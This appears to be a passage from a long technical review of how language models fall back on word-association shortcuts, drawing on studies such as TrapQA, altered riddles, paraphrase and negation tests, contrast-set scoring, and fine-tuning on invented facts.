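*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains the mistake as a competition between two paths. Each path starts from a cue in the question, which the paper calls a key, and leads to a task. "50 metres" leads to choosing a way to travel by distance, and that gives "walk". "Car wash" leads to getting the car there, and that gives "drive". The starting weight of a path is the frequency of its cue in the training text, multiplied by the share of the cue's appearances that go with the task. If both paths lead equally firmly to their answers, the odds of walking are

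$$\frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})} \approx \frac{\pi(\text{50 metres}) \times \pi(\text{choose by distance} \mid \text{50 metres})}{\pi(\text{car wash}) \times \pi(\text{get the car there} \mid \text{car wash})}$$

where π stands for these frequencies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that short distances are ten times as common in the training text as car washes. Suppose also that 80% of the short distances go with choosing a way to travel, and 40% of the car washes go with getting a car there. The odds are then 10 × 0.8 / 0.4, or 20 to 1, and the model recommends walking about 95% of the time.

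This calculation assumes that once both cues are present, the rest of the question does not affect which of the two candidates the model favors. According to the paper, the assumption suits cues that rarely appear together in training, because the model has had no chance to learn which of them matters when both are present.

If the model has learned that, the assumption fails and the error may disappear. In the example, if the whole question favours the car-wash path by 50 to 1, the odds of walking become 20/50, and the model recommends walking only 29% of the time. The paper also covers intermediate cases, in which the prompt can raise or lower the weight of any path by at most a factor of B. In the worst case for the shortcut, its weight falls by a factor of B and the weight of the right path rises by the same factor, so the shortcut still outweighs the right path if its starting advantage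 is more than B². With a starting advantage of 20, this is true if B is below about 4.5.

There is good evidence that the prompt shifts the balance. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times without instructions, and it never recommended driving. When Jo told it to set out the situation, task, action and result, it recommended driving 85% of the time. The two cues were the same, but the instruction made the model put the goal into words before choosing. The effect is fragile, however. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with this instruction alone, but only 0% or 30% of the time when the instruction was part of a longer prompt like those companies use in products.

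The looser idea of a competition fits the evidence better. Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred "walk" to "drive" for a car wash and for a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. It was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds depending on the model. Even the smallest of these shifts divides the odds of walking by about seven.

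For six of the models, the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. They switched to driving only once the car wash was far enough away, at a distance that ranged from 200 metres to 3 kilometres depending on the model. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would recommend driving at any distance. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving to a car wash 100 metres away, but mainly because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

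None of this shows that word frequencies in the training text set the starting weights. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* does not measure those frequencies or report results for the car-wash question itself, and it limits its conclusions to the models' behaviour.

### Everyday questions in TrapQA

The same paper introduced TrapQA, a two-part test, in July 2026. The everyday part is the set of 500 questions built from human word associations. The researchers sorted the associations into eight kinds of situation, such as tasks that require a vehicle. GPT wrote the questions, Claude checked them, and the researchers removed weak ones by hand.

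In one question, a trailer's clearance tag has been printed, and a tester is waiting at the pad to pull the trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery. The options are to tow the trailer there or walk over without it. The tester needs the trailer, but at least one model chose to walk.

| Model | Errors in 500 questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
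| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat version) | 182 | 36.4% |

At least one model failed on 211 of the questions, and DeepSeek missed 182 of those. Guessing on 500 two-option questions would give an error rate between about 46% and 54%, and all four models did better than that. The base models that preferred "medication" to "guest" did worse than chance. The low error rates suggest that the strict assumption about the prompt can't hold for most of these questions. If it did, and the associations in the training text resembled people's, the models would choose the tempting option most of the time.

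TrapQA has no unchanged twins for these questions. In a twin of the trailer question, the tester could need only the printed tag. Without such a twin, a model could answer correctly just because it tends to choose the more thorough option.

The paper also reports no human scores, which matters because some of the right answers depend on custom. In one question, someone needs to tell a lighting operator about a spare cable during a live performance. The answer counted as right is to send a headset message rather than tap the operator on the shoulder, but a reasonable person might disagree.

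### Checking that the model knows the facts

A wrong answer to a changed question may just mean that the model lacks a fact. To rule this out, researchers also ask about the fact without the misleading context.

The other part of TrapQA does this with 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question describes a person in terms that fit both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the models also answered questions about whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did.

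| Model and setting | Errors | Both facts right | Errors when both facts were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
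| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |

Depending on the model, 36% to 80% of errors came on questions where the model had both facts right. The paper concludes that these models had the knowledge but failed to use it. Gemini helped write the questions, so comparing its low error rates with those of the other models may not be fair.

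But a model can pass a yes-or-no check by luck. If it knows one fact and guesses the other, it will get both right about as often as it gets only one right. GPT-5.2 with high thinking got exactly one fact right on 362 questions, and it chose the wrong scientist on 133 of them. If it also got both facts right by luck on 362 questions, and chose the wrong scientist at the same rate, those questions would account for 133 of the 159 errors it made when it got both facts right. Similarly, luck could account for all such errors by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner, but only 16 of the 57 by Gemini with low thinking. Gemini's few errors are therefore better evidence of unused knowledge than the larger numbers for some other models. Asking about each fact several times would make the check stricter.

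When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models can compare facts in the prompt, so their difficulty must be in recalling the decisive fact while answering the question.

The paper rules out fame as the shortcut. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, and every model made errors less often on those than on the rest. The paper suggests that the misleading association is between a scientist and something specific, such as a prize or a university. One way to test this would be to count how often the two appear together in an open corpus.

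In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,145 requests that can't succeed, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes, and added irrelevant numbers that could prompt a calculation. For four models, they took the cases where the model noticed the problem but carried out the request anyway, and asked about the relevant fact without the original task. The model now rejected the impossible idea in over 90% of these cases. This is weak evidence about whether models lack the knowledge, because they had already noticed the problem the first time. The check would be more useful for answers in which the model raised no objection.

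### Riddles without the trick

Riddles are useful for this kind of test because models have often seen both the question and its answer. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are three people: a grandfather, a father and a son. In the changed version, they catch four fish, and the plain answer is that there are four people.

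Nine models answered every question ten times, without a thinking mode. They got 84.9% of the real riddles right but only 50.7% of the changed ones. A hundred adults did better on the changed riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the real ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the changed riddles, the model had answered as if the question contained a trick.

Random guessing would score well below the 50.7% average, because models wrote their own answers. A few items list options, such as three doors, but on most items a random guess would almost never be right. The average also combines very different scores. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6% of the changed riddles right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0%, while the other seven models scored between 39% and 58%.

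Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorized the original riddles by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking for the rest, word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the changed version. This link held after accounting for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability. Here the shortcut links a whole familiar question to its stored answer, rather than one word to another. But remembering a riddle doesn't always lead to the mistake, since Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many as Claude and rarely made it.

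Logic puzzles let researchers change the story and the rules separately. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund's *Beyond Memorization* (2026) used puzzles such as the muddy children, in which each child sees every forehead except their own. Someone announces that at least one child is muddy, and the children work out their own state from what the others say they know. In one new story, gymnasts work out whether they have reached a final. This is close to a paraphrase, because the logic and the right answer stay the same, and most of the models did well on it.

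When Gabay and colleagues changed the rules so that each person sees only some of the others, accuracy fell sharply in every model. These puzzles are harder for anyone, so the fall alone doesn't prove that the models had relied on a familiar solution. Comparing stories with identical logic is more informative. Under the new rules, GPT-5 did better with new stories than with classic ones, which suggests that the classic stories led it to the wrong solution. The smaller GPT-5-nano, however, did better with the classic ones.

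### Whether the wording misleads people too

One objection is that these questions break the norms of conversation. People usually mention only what is relevant, so saying that the car wash is 50 metres away implies that the distance matters. Similarly, "How is that possible?" implies that there is something to explain. A model that accepts these implications may be interpreting the speaker sensibly. Giving people the same wording would test this.

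The objection is partly right about the car-wash question. Opper had 10,000 people choose between "drive" and "walk" through a survey platform, and 71.5% chose to drive. The wording may have misled many of the others, though some may have answered carelessly. But people still did far better than the models, since only about one in five models recommended driving on a single try.

The objection is weaker for CORE-100, where the raters almost always chose the demanding action when it was needed and rarely when it wasn't. It is also weaker for the changed riddles, where people looked for a trick in only 11.6% of their answers, compared with 49.7% for the models. That comparison slightly favours people, because the study excluded people's answers to riddles they already knew, while the models had memorised many of the originals. TrapQA and BrainBench have no human scores, so the objection remains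 unanswered for them.

### Which failures have gone

Several models now answer the original car-wash question reliably, but the question and its answer may be in their training data, so this is no longer good evidence that they have overcome the problem. New questions of the same type are a better test. In CORE-100, models chose the right action in 73% of answers when an object had to be present, compared with 92% to 100% for other hidden requirements. GPT-5.4 did so in only 47%. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. But two of the ten models answered nearly all the changed questions of every type correctly. With the twins included, DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the human raters.

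The requests with irrelevant numbers are still difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly rejected 54.8% of them and GPT-5.5 rejected 45.5%, the two best scores among 12 models. Wu and colleagues chose requests that a strong reasoning model had already failed, so these scores don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. When they told two models to check first whether the task was possible, both scored substantially higher. But every request in the test is impossible, so the instruction may only have made the models more likely to reject any request.

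The newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026, so the scores may overstate how often current models fail.

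## Rewording the question and changing its meaning

A common way to check whether a model understands a question is to reword it, but getting the same answer can't rule out the co-occurrence shortcut if both versions contain the word associated with that answer. For example, "What colour is the sky?" and "Could you tell me the sky's colour?" both contain "sky". A model that answers "blue" only because "sky" and "blue" often appear together would give the same answer to both.

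*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives examples of how loosely wording and meaning are connected. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing but share no words. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the meaning without changing any other word. A test can therefore vary wording and meaning separately.

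### Four versions of the sky question

Suppose the original question is "On a clear day at noon, is the sky blue or green?" A pairing rule chooses the option that appears more often with the key word, "sky".

| Key word | Meaning | Question | Pairing rule | Rule that uses meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Which colour is the sky at noon on a clear day, blue or green? | Blue (right) | Blue (right) |
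| Kept | Changed | Which colour is the sky not at noon on a clear day, blue or green? | Blue (wrong) | Green (right) |
| Changed | Kept | Looking straight up from a rooftop at noon in fine weather, which colour do you see, blue or green? | No prediction, so a guess | Blue (right) |
| Changed | Changed | Looking straight up from a rooftop at noon in fine weather, which colour do you not see, blue or green? | No prediction, so a guess | Green (right) |

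The paraphrase that keeps "sky" can't show which rule the model follows, since both rules lead to the right answer. The negated question that keeps "sky" is the best test because the two rules lead to opposite answers.

The rooftop questions are harder to interpret. "Fine weather" may have its own association with "blue", so a model could rely on that pairing instead. It would then get the plain rooftop question right and the negated one wrong, which is a reason to include both. The unusual wording may also make the questions harder for a model that does use meaning.

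A model could pass the negated questions with a slightly better shortcut, such as choosing the less associated option whenever the question contains "not". To catch this, researchers can include questions where "not" makes no difference to the answer. They can also change the meaning in other ways, such as swapping who did what to whom. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, give a pair of questions about two plant genera, Marsilea and Brabejum. The first asks which has more species and the second asks which has "less", so the right answer switches although only one word has changed and both names remain.

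In questions about named people and companies, the key word is hard to change without changing the meaning. "Bell Labs", for example, has no synonym. A researcher could call it "the laboratory where the transistor was invented", but answering the question would then require that fact as well. Most paraphrases of factual questions keep the name, so they resemble the first row of the table.

### Running the test

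One or two paraphrases per question are too few. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded problems from three well-known tests and gave them to eight open models. Across all the rewordings, 67.2% of problems had at least one version that changed the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Testing a single rewording found only 30% of those cases, while testing five found 74% and testing ten found 93%.

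Testers also have to check that each paraphrase keeps the meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and kept only those that shared less than 80% of their words with the original. Two language models then removed any that seemed to change the meaning. When people judged about 1,250 of the remaining pairs, they agreed that both questions had the same meaning in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

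Researchers should test each version of the question in several prompt formats, varying the layout and the instructions around the question, such as whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers. They should also send the identical prompt more than once. According to *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), repeated requests can produce different outputs even with settings that should prevent this. Otherwise, researchers could mistake this variation for an effect of wording.

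A test that changes a question's meaning needs a paraphrase as a control, because rewording alone can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only reworded one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is not good evidence that the model is sensitive to gender. Similarly, if a model asked about the sky switches from "blue" to "green" on 15% of negated questions and 14% of paraphrases, it is probably not responding to the negation. Where the model's probabilities are available, researchers can also compare them before and after a change to detect shifts too small to change the answer. The negation ratio used with controlled training text makes this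 kind of comparison.

### Scoring whole groups

The mean over all versions does not show which of them fail. Researchers should also report the score on each kind of change, the spread across wordings and formats, and the lowest score. The whole-group score is also useful, and it counts a group of related questions as right only if the model answers all of them correctly. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) introduced this measure as "contrast consistency".

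Take an invented test with 20 groups of five questions. Each group has an original question, three paraphrases that keep the key word, and a negated version with the opposite answer. These three systems all have a mean accuracy of 80%:

| System | Mean | Lowest-scoring version | Whole groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the pairing | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Has an 80% chance of getting each question right | 80% | About 70% | 33% |
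| Gets all versions right in 16 groups and none in the other four | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The system that follows the pairing gets four questions right in every group, so it never gets a whole group right. The system with scattered errors gets a whole group right 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Each version has only 20 questions, so this system's score on its worst version falls to about 70% by chance. A small gap between versions is therefore weak evidence that a system relies on a cue.

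Whole-group scores can also distinguish a shortcut from guessing, which the overall score on a balanced set can't do. Suppose each group has two questions with the same two options and opposite answers. A pairing rule and random guessing both average 50% on individual questions. But the pairing rule gets exactly one question right in each pair, so it scores 0% on whole pairs, while random guessing gets both right in 25% of pairs on average.

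Johnson and Marasović worked out which whole-group scores are possible at a given accuracy. With n pairs and a right answers in total, the number of pairs that are wholly right, c, satisfies

$$\max(0,\; a - n) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \left\lfloor \frac{a}{2} \right\rfloor$$

If a model answers 150 of the 200 questions in 100 pairs correctly, then c, the number of pairs with both answers right, must be between 50 and 75. If the errors fell at random, c would be about 56, so a c of 55 would not suggest that the model handles related questions together.

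*CONDAQA*, a reading test about negation by Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), shows a similar gap with real models. Each group has a passage from Wikipedia, a paraphrase of it, a version where the negation applies to something else, and a version without the negation. The question stays the same. The best model got 73.3% of the questions right but only 42.2% of the groups, while people scored 91.5% and 81%. If the model's errors had been spread at random, it would have got about 29% of the groups right, so it showed some grasp of how the versions related. The test is more lenient than the invented one, however, because removing the negation changed the answer to only 77.7% of the questions. For the rest, a model could ignore that edit and still be right.

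A whole-group score also depends on the size of the groups, since every extra version is another chance to fail. In *The Wording Effect*, Phi-4, an open model from 2024, solved 93.4% of the original problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, but only 38.2% in every wording. A drop this large could occur even if rewording made the problems no harder, because a model with an independent 93.4% chance of solving each of 14 versions would solve all 14 only 38% of the time. The comparison is approximate because Thakur and colleagues give the number of rewordings per problem as roughly 13 in one place and an average of 20.2 in another. The mean score across all wordings would help to show how much the rewording itself lowered performance.

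### Stable answers without understanding

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, an early collection of paraphrases for testing factual knowledge, with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both be completed with the same channel. Elazar and colleagues measured consistency as the share of paraphrase pairs for which the model gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

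| System | Right with the original pattern | Consistency | Right with every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| Always gives the relation's most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The simple baseline is perfectly consistent, although it doesn't use the programme's name. Kang and Choi's counting baseline, which recovered about 60% of a similar set of facts, would also be perfectly consistent, because every paraphrase keeps the subject. A rule that ignores what the question asks could therefore beat BERT-large on both accuracy and consistency.

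BERT's inconsistency is evidence against the simplest version of the word-pairing explanation. If BERT had used only the pairing between the subject and the answer, changing "premiered" to "originally aired" would have made no difference. The change would matter if BERT associated the sentence pattern with the answer, and the later causal study by some of the same researchers found such associations in BERT-like models.

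A model can also be stable across wordings because it rarely answers. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B was among the steadiest models on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, with mixed results on only 4.2% of questions. But it got 0.9% of the original questions right, and in a further test on part of SimpleQA, it left 95% unanswered.

### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

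*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), the MIT study of sentence patterns that Zewe described, tests the words and the meaning separately. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, such as the link between Paris and France. They gave each subject area, such as country or genre, its own sentence pattern, meaning a fixed sequence of parts of speech. One pattern for countries reads "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

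They then changed the words of these sentences and checked whether the model still completed them with the right name. They also put the names from one area into another area's pattern. These are the scores for the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters:

| Wording | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
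| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

With the area's own pattern, antonyms, which change the meaning but keep the sentence pattern, lowered the score by only two points. A paraphrase, which keeps the meaning but changes the pattern, lowered it by 17. We would expect the opposite if the model used a rule based on meaning. The paraphrase also lowered the score more than antonyms did in models with 1 billion and 13 billion parameters.

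The antonyms are a weaker test than they seem because some of them cancel each other out. In the antonym version of the country sentence, two things "lack a superficial detachment", which means nearly the same as being associated. Other antonym versions, such as "rarely connects to", do reverse the meaning.

The drop to between 0.43 and 0.51 with another area's pattern is also hard to call a failure of understanding. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote neutral sentences, so "association" could refer to a country, a capital or a genre. During fine-tuning, the pattern was the main clue to which one was meant. In one test item, the expected associate of the United Kingdom was London, but the sentence used the country pattern and the model wrote "England", which is a reasonable completion. The experiment shows that models readily learn a sentence pattern as a cue, but it is weaker evidence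 about whether they would follow the cue when the sentence clearly calls for something else.

The paper's best-known example is "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which keeps the parts of speech of "Where is Paris located?" and still gets the answer "France". Such answers appear to be uncommon. With random words, the 7-billion-parameter model was right only 22% of the time, and it did slightly better with the wrong area's pattern than with the right one. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough to trigger the answer, the model would have scored about as well with random words as with antonyms.

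The model may just remember that Paris goes with France, whatever the sentence. Shaib and colleagues reason that a model with only memorised pairs would do equally well with every pattern, and the fine-tuned models did not. The test with random words is also evidence against memorised pairs alone, because "Paris" is still there but the model usually fails to give the right answer. Memorised pairs may still explain why the model was right about half the time with another area's pattern. The results fit a model that uses both the pair of names and the familiar sentence, with each reinforcing the other.

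Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models without fine-tuning them, using instructions from FlanV2, a public training collection. One task was to label short posts as positive, negative or neutral, and the other was natural language inference. In each cell, the first score is for patterns they counted as familiar to the model, and the second is for the rest.

| Model and task | Synonyms | Antonyms | Random words |
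|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, labelling posts | 0.69, 0.36 | 0.50, 0.14 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, inference | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.89, 0.74 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, labelling posts | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.83, 0.56 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, inference | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.60, 0.56 |

These results are much less convincing than those for OLMo-2. Shaib and colleagues call them speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. They counted a pattern as familiar for an item if the model got that item right with the exact wording. A model will tend to do worse on prompts that resemble ones it has already failed, so some gap would appear even if patterns and subject areas were not linked. The samples also look small, since all four of Llama's scores for labelling posts with familiar patterns, including 0.50 for paraphrases, could come from as few as six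 prompts.

Oddly, GPT-4o also did twice as well on inference with random words as with synonyms. Both versions keep the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the difference. Llama's inference scores barely change between familiar and unfamiliar patterns. Shaib and colleagues suggest this is because the model memorised items, but a model that didn't depend on the pattern would produce the same result. They did not test any reasoning models.

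### Unstable answers from a capable model

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In 2024, Mizrahi and colleagues found large differences between wordings of the same instructions. These early results made models look very fragile, and a model that loses 76 points because of its prompt's layout might seem to have no real ability.

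Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt formats in *Flaw or Artifact?* and found that the scoring method can cause much of the variation in scores across formats. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When they let the model write an answer and had another language model compare it with the right one, the standard deviation across formats fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The model had the ability in every format, but scoring by probabilities failed to show this in some. This is an example of the difference between performance and competence, which also matters when comparing models with people.

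Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely a product of scoring, but this holds better for averages than for single questions. They had people mark the model's answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, in all 12 formats. For 73% of the questions, the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. For the other 27%, it was right in some formats and wrong in others, though the format may not have been the cause. On the hardest science test, the share that varied was 48%.

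A faulty paraphrase can make a model look unstable too. The most damaging change in *The Wording Effect* was to break a problem into a series of smaller questions, which turned 48.9% of right answers into wrong ones. In the paper's example, the problem is to add up the thickness of four books. The reworded version asks how much thinner the third book is than the second, and Phi-4 replies that it has too little information. The paper prints only part of this version, and that part doesn't give the thickness of any book, so Phi-4 may have been right. Language models checked these rewordings, and Thakur and colleagues say they have not compared the checks with human judgement.

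In the same study, adding blank space alone turned 11.7% of right answers wrong, even though it can't change what a problem means. But this isn't evidence of word pairing, since every word stayed the same.

### How stable newer models are

GPT-4.1, from 2025, was the strongest model on factual questions in the study by Faghih and colleagues. Its average barely changed on those questions and fell by about four points on maths, but many individual questions had mixed results:

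| Test | Original wording | Mean across wordings | Questions with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On the two factual tests, a mixed result can mean that the model answered one version of a question and declined to answer another. On SimpleQA, the mean barely changes because gains on some questions almost exactly offset losses on others.

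Larger models are usually more consistent when a question is reworded. Faghih and colleagues found this across six sizes of Qwen 3, and long reasoning before the answer also helped. *RoParQ* (2025) reports the same trend for other models, though some inconsistency remained. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a program to write paraphrases and tested models on them. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on any single paraphrase, but for some questions they still failed on the worst one.

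*Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), covers more recent models. For each of six multiple-choice tests, they took the kind of paraphrase that lowered the score most. The average drop was 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered scores more, by 6.49 points for Claude and 9.32 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation may not come from the wording.

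*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models on ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas. Each model gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The test also doesn't count any verdict as right or wrong.

All of these measurements use paraphrases that keep the question's meaning. Claude Opus 4.5's drop of 0.38 points is consistent with understanding the questions, but also with relying on key words that the paraphrases kept. Tests like CORE-100, where a small edit reverses the right answer, are more informative about newer models.

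## Training models on controlled text

It is hard to tell whether a finished model has learned a fact or only a word pairing, because texts that state the fact also create the pairing. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the training text themselves, which lets them control the pairings. They can teach the same facts to two copies of a model through different sentences, so any difference in the results must come from the sentences. If the facts are invented, the models can't have learned them earlier.

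### The same facts, stated directly or indirectly

In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 pairs of facts. Each pair gives a country's capital city and the animal the city is famous for. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion.

The first set of training text states each fact directly in ten ways, such as "Copperton serves as the capital of Andoria". The second set refers to the answer only indirectly, using three patterns. In one pattern, a passage gives each of four cities a colour and then states that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. To predict "green", a model has to connect Andoria with Copperton and then find Copperton's colour. The colours and the other three cities are random, so "green" has no connection to Copperton outside the passage. The other two patterns are multiple-choice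 questions answered with a letter.

Zhang, Li and Wu fine-tuned copies of LLaMA 3 (with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Gemma (7 billion) on one text or the other. They then checked what the models had learned with two ratios. The comparison ratio sets the right answer against another answer of the same kind:

$$\text{comparison ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{P(\text{London} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}$$

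The negation ratio keeps the answer and adds "not" to the sentence:

$$\text{negation ratio} = \frac{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is})}{P(\text{Paris} \mid \text{The capital city of France is not})}$$

A model that has only the pairing should prefer "Paris" to "London", but "not" should make little difference to it. These invented probabilities show the contrast:

| What the model has learned | "Paris" after "is" | "London" after "is" | "Paris" after "is not" | Comparison ratio | Negation ratio |
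|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pairing | 60% | 2% | 55% | 30 | 1.1 |
| The fact | 60% | 2% | 3% | 30 | 20 |

After training on direct statements, the models had a high comparison ratio and a negation ratio close to 1, which is the pattern in the first row. After training on indirect statements, both ratios were well above 1.

Another possible explanation for a negation ratio near 1 is that a base model has the fact but fails to take "not" into account when it answers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open base models on whether statements containing a negation were true. Simple classifiers could determine almost perfectly from each model's internal numbers whether a statement was true, but several of the models did not use this information in their answers. Training these models further to be assistants corrected this.

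Comparing the two texts partly addresses this, since the same models did respond to "not" after training on the indirect text. But the direct text contains the exact sentence "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", and the models were trained on it several times. They may have memorised the sentence so firmly that one extra word hardly affected how they completed it.

### What the models could do with the facts

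The models also answered five kinds of question, each after five worked examples. These are the scores for LLaMA 3 8B. The guessing column gives the score expected from picking at random from the options given or, where there are none, from the 20 invented names or animals.

| Task | Example | Guessing | Direct text | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 5% | 100% | 100% |
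| Multiple choice | The same question with four options | 25% | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 5% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 50% | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 5% | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Both texts seemed to work perfectly on the simple questions, and a difference appeared only on the other tasks. A larger model did not help. After training on the direct text, LLaMA 3 70B scored 42.5% on multiple choice and 35.0% on two-step questions.

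Zhang, Li and Wu conclude that models trained on direct statements learn mostly co-occurrence and little factual knowledge. The multiple-choice score is a reason to doubt this wording. "Copperton" appears in sentences with "lion" and with no other animal, so a rule that picks the most frequent partner would get every multiple-choice question and every reversed question right. The models must have learned something narrower than the pairing, probably a habit of ending a particular kind of sentence with a particular word.

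The indirect text doesn't remove the pairing either. Each passage about Andoria's capital mentions Copperton and three other cities, so all four co-occur with Andoria equally within that passage. Over several passages, however, Copperton appears every time and the others change. If the three others are a random draw from the remaining 19 cities, the chance that any of them appears in all three passages about a country is at most

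$$19 \times \left(\frac{3}{19}\right)^3 = 0.075$$

For at least 92% of countries, the most frequent partner is therefore the right city, so a counting rule would do well on this text too. The two texts differ in the word the model has to predict. Training on direct statements rewards the model for producing "Copperton" after "Andoria", while training on the colour passages rewards it for using the link between them to predict a different word.

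Two more features of the test limit what can be concluded from the high scores. Every city has one country and one animal, so a model could answer the two-step questions by going from each name to its partner, without distinguishing "capital of" from any other relation. Giving each country a second city, such as its largest port, would test this. Also, two of the three indirect patterns are multiple-choice questions, and Zhang, Li and Wu note in an appendix that the multiple-choice score is not meaningful for a model trained on such questions. The two-step score is better evidence because none of the patterns is a two-step question.

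The direct text did teach the models something usable, since 38.8% on the two-step questions is far above the 5% expected from guessing.

### Resetting layers to find what the model learned

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. Fine-tuning changes the parameters in all of them. To find out which changes mattered, Zhang, Li and Wu restored the original parameters one layer after another and tested the model after each step. They did this once from the bottom of the stack up and once from the top down.

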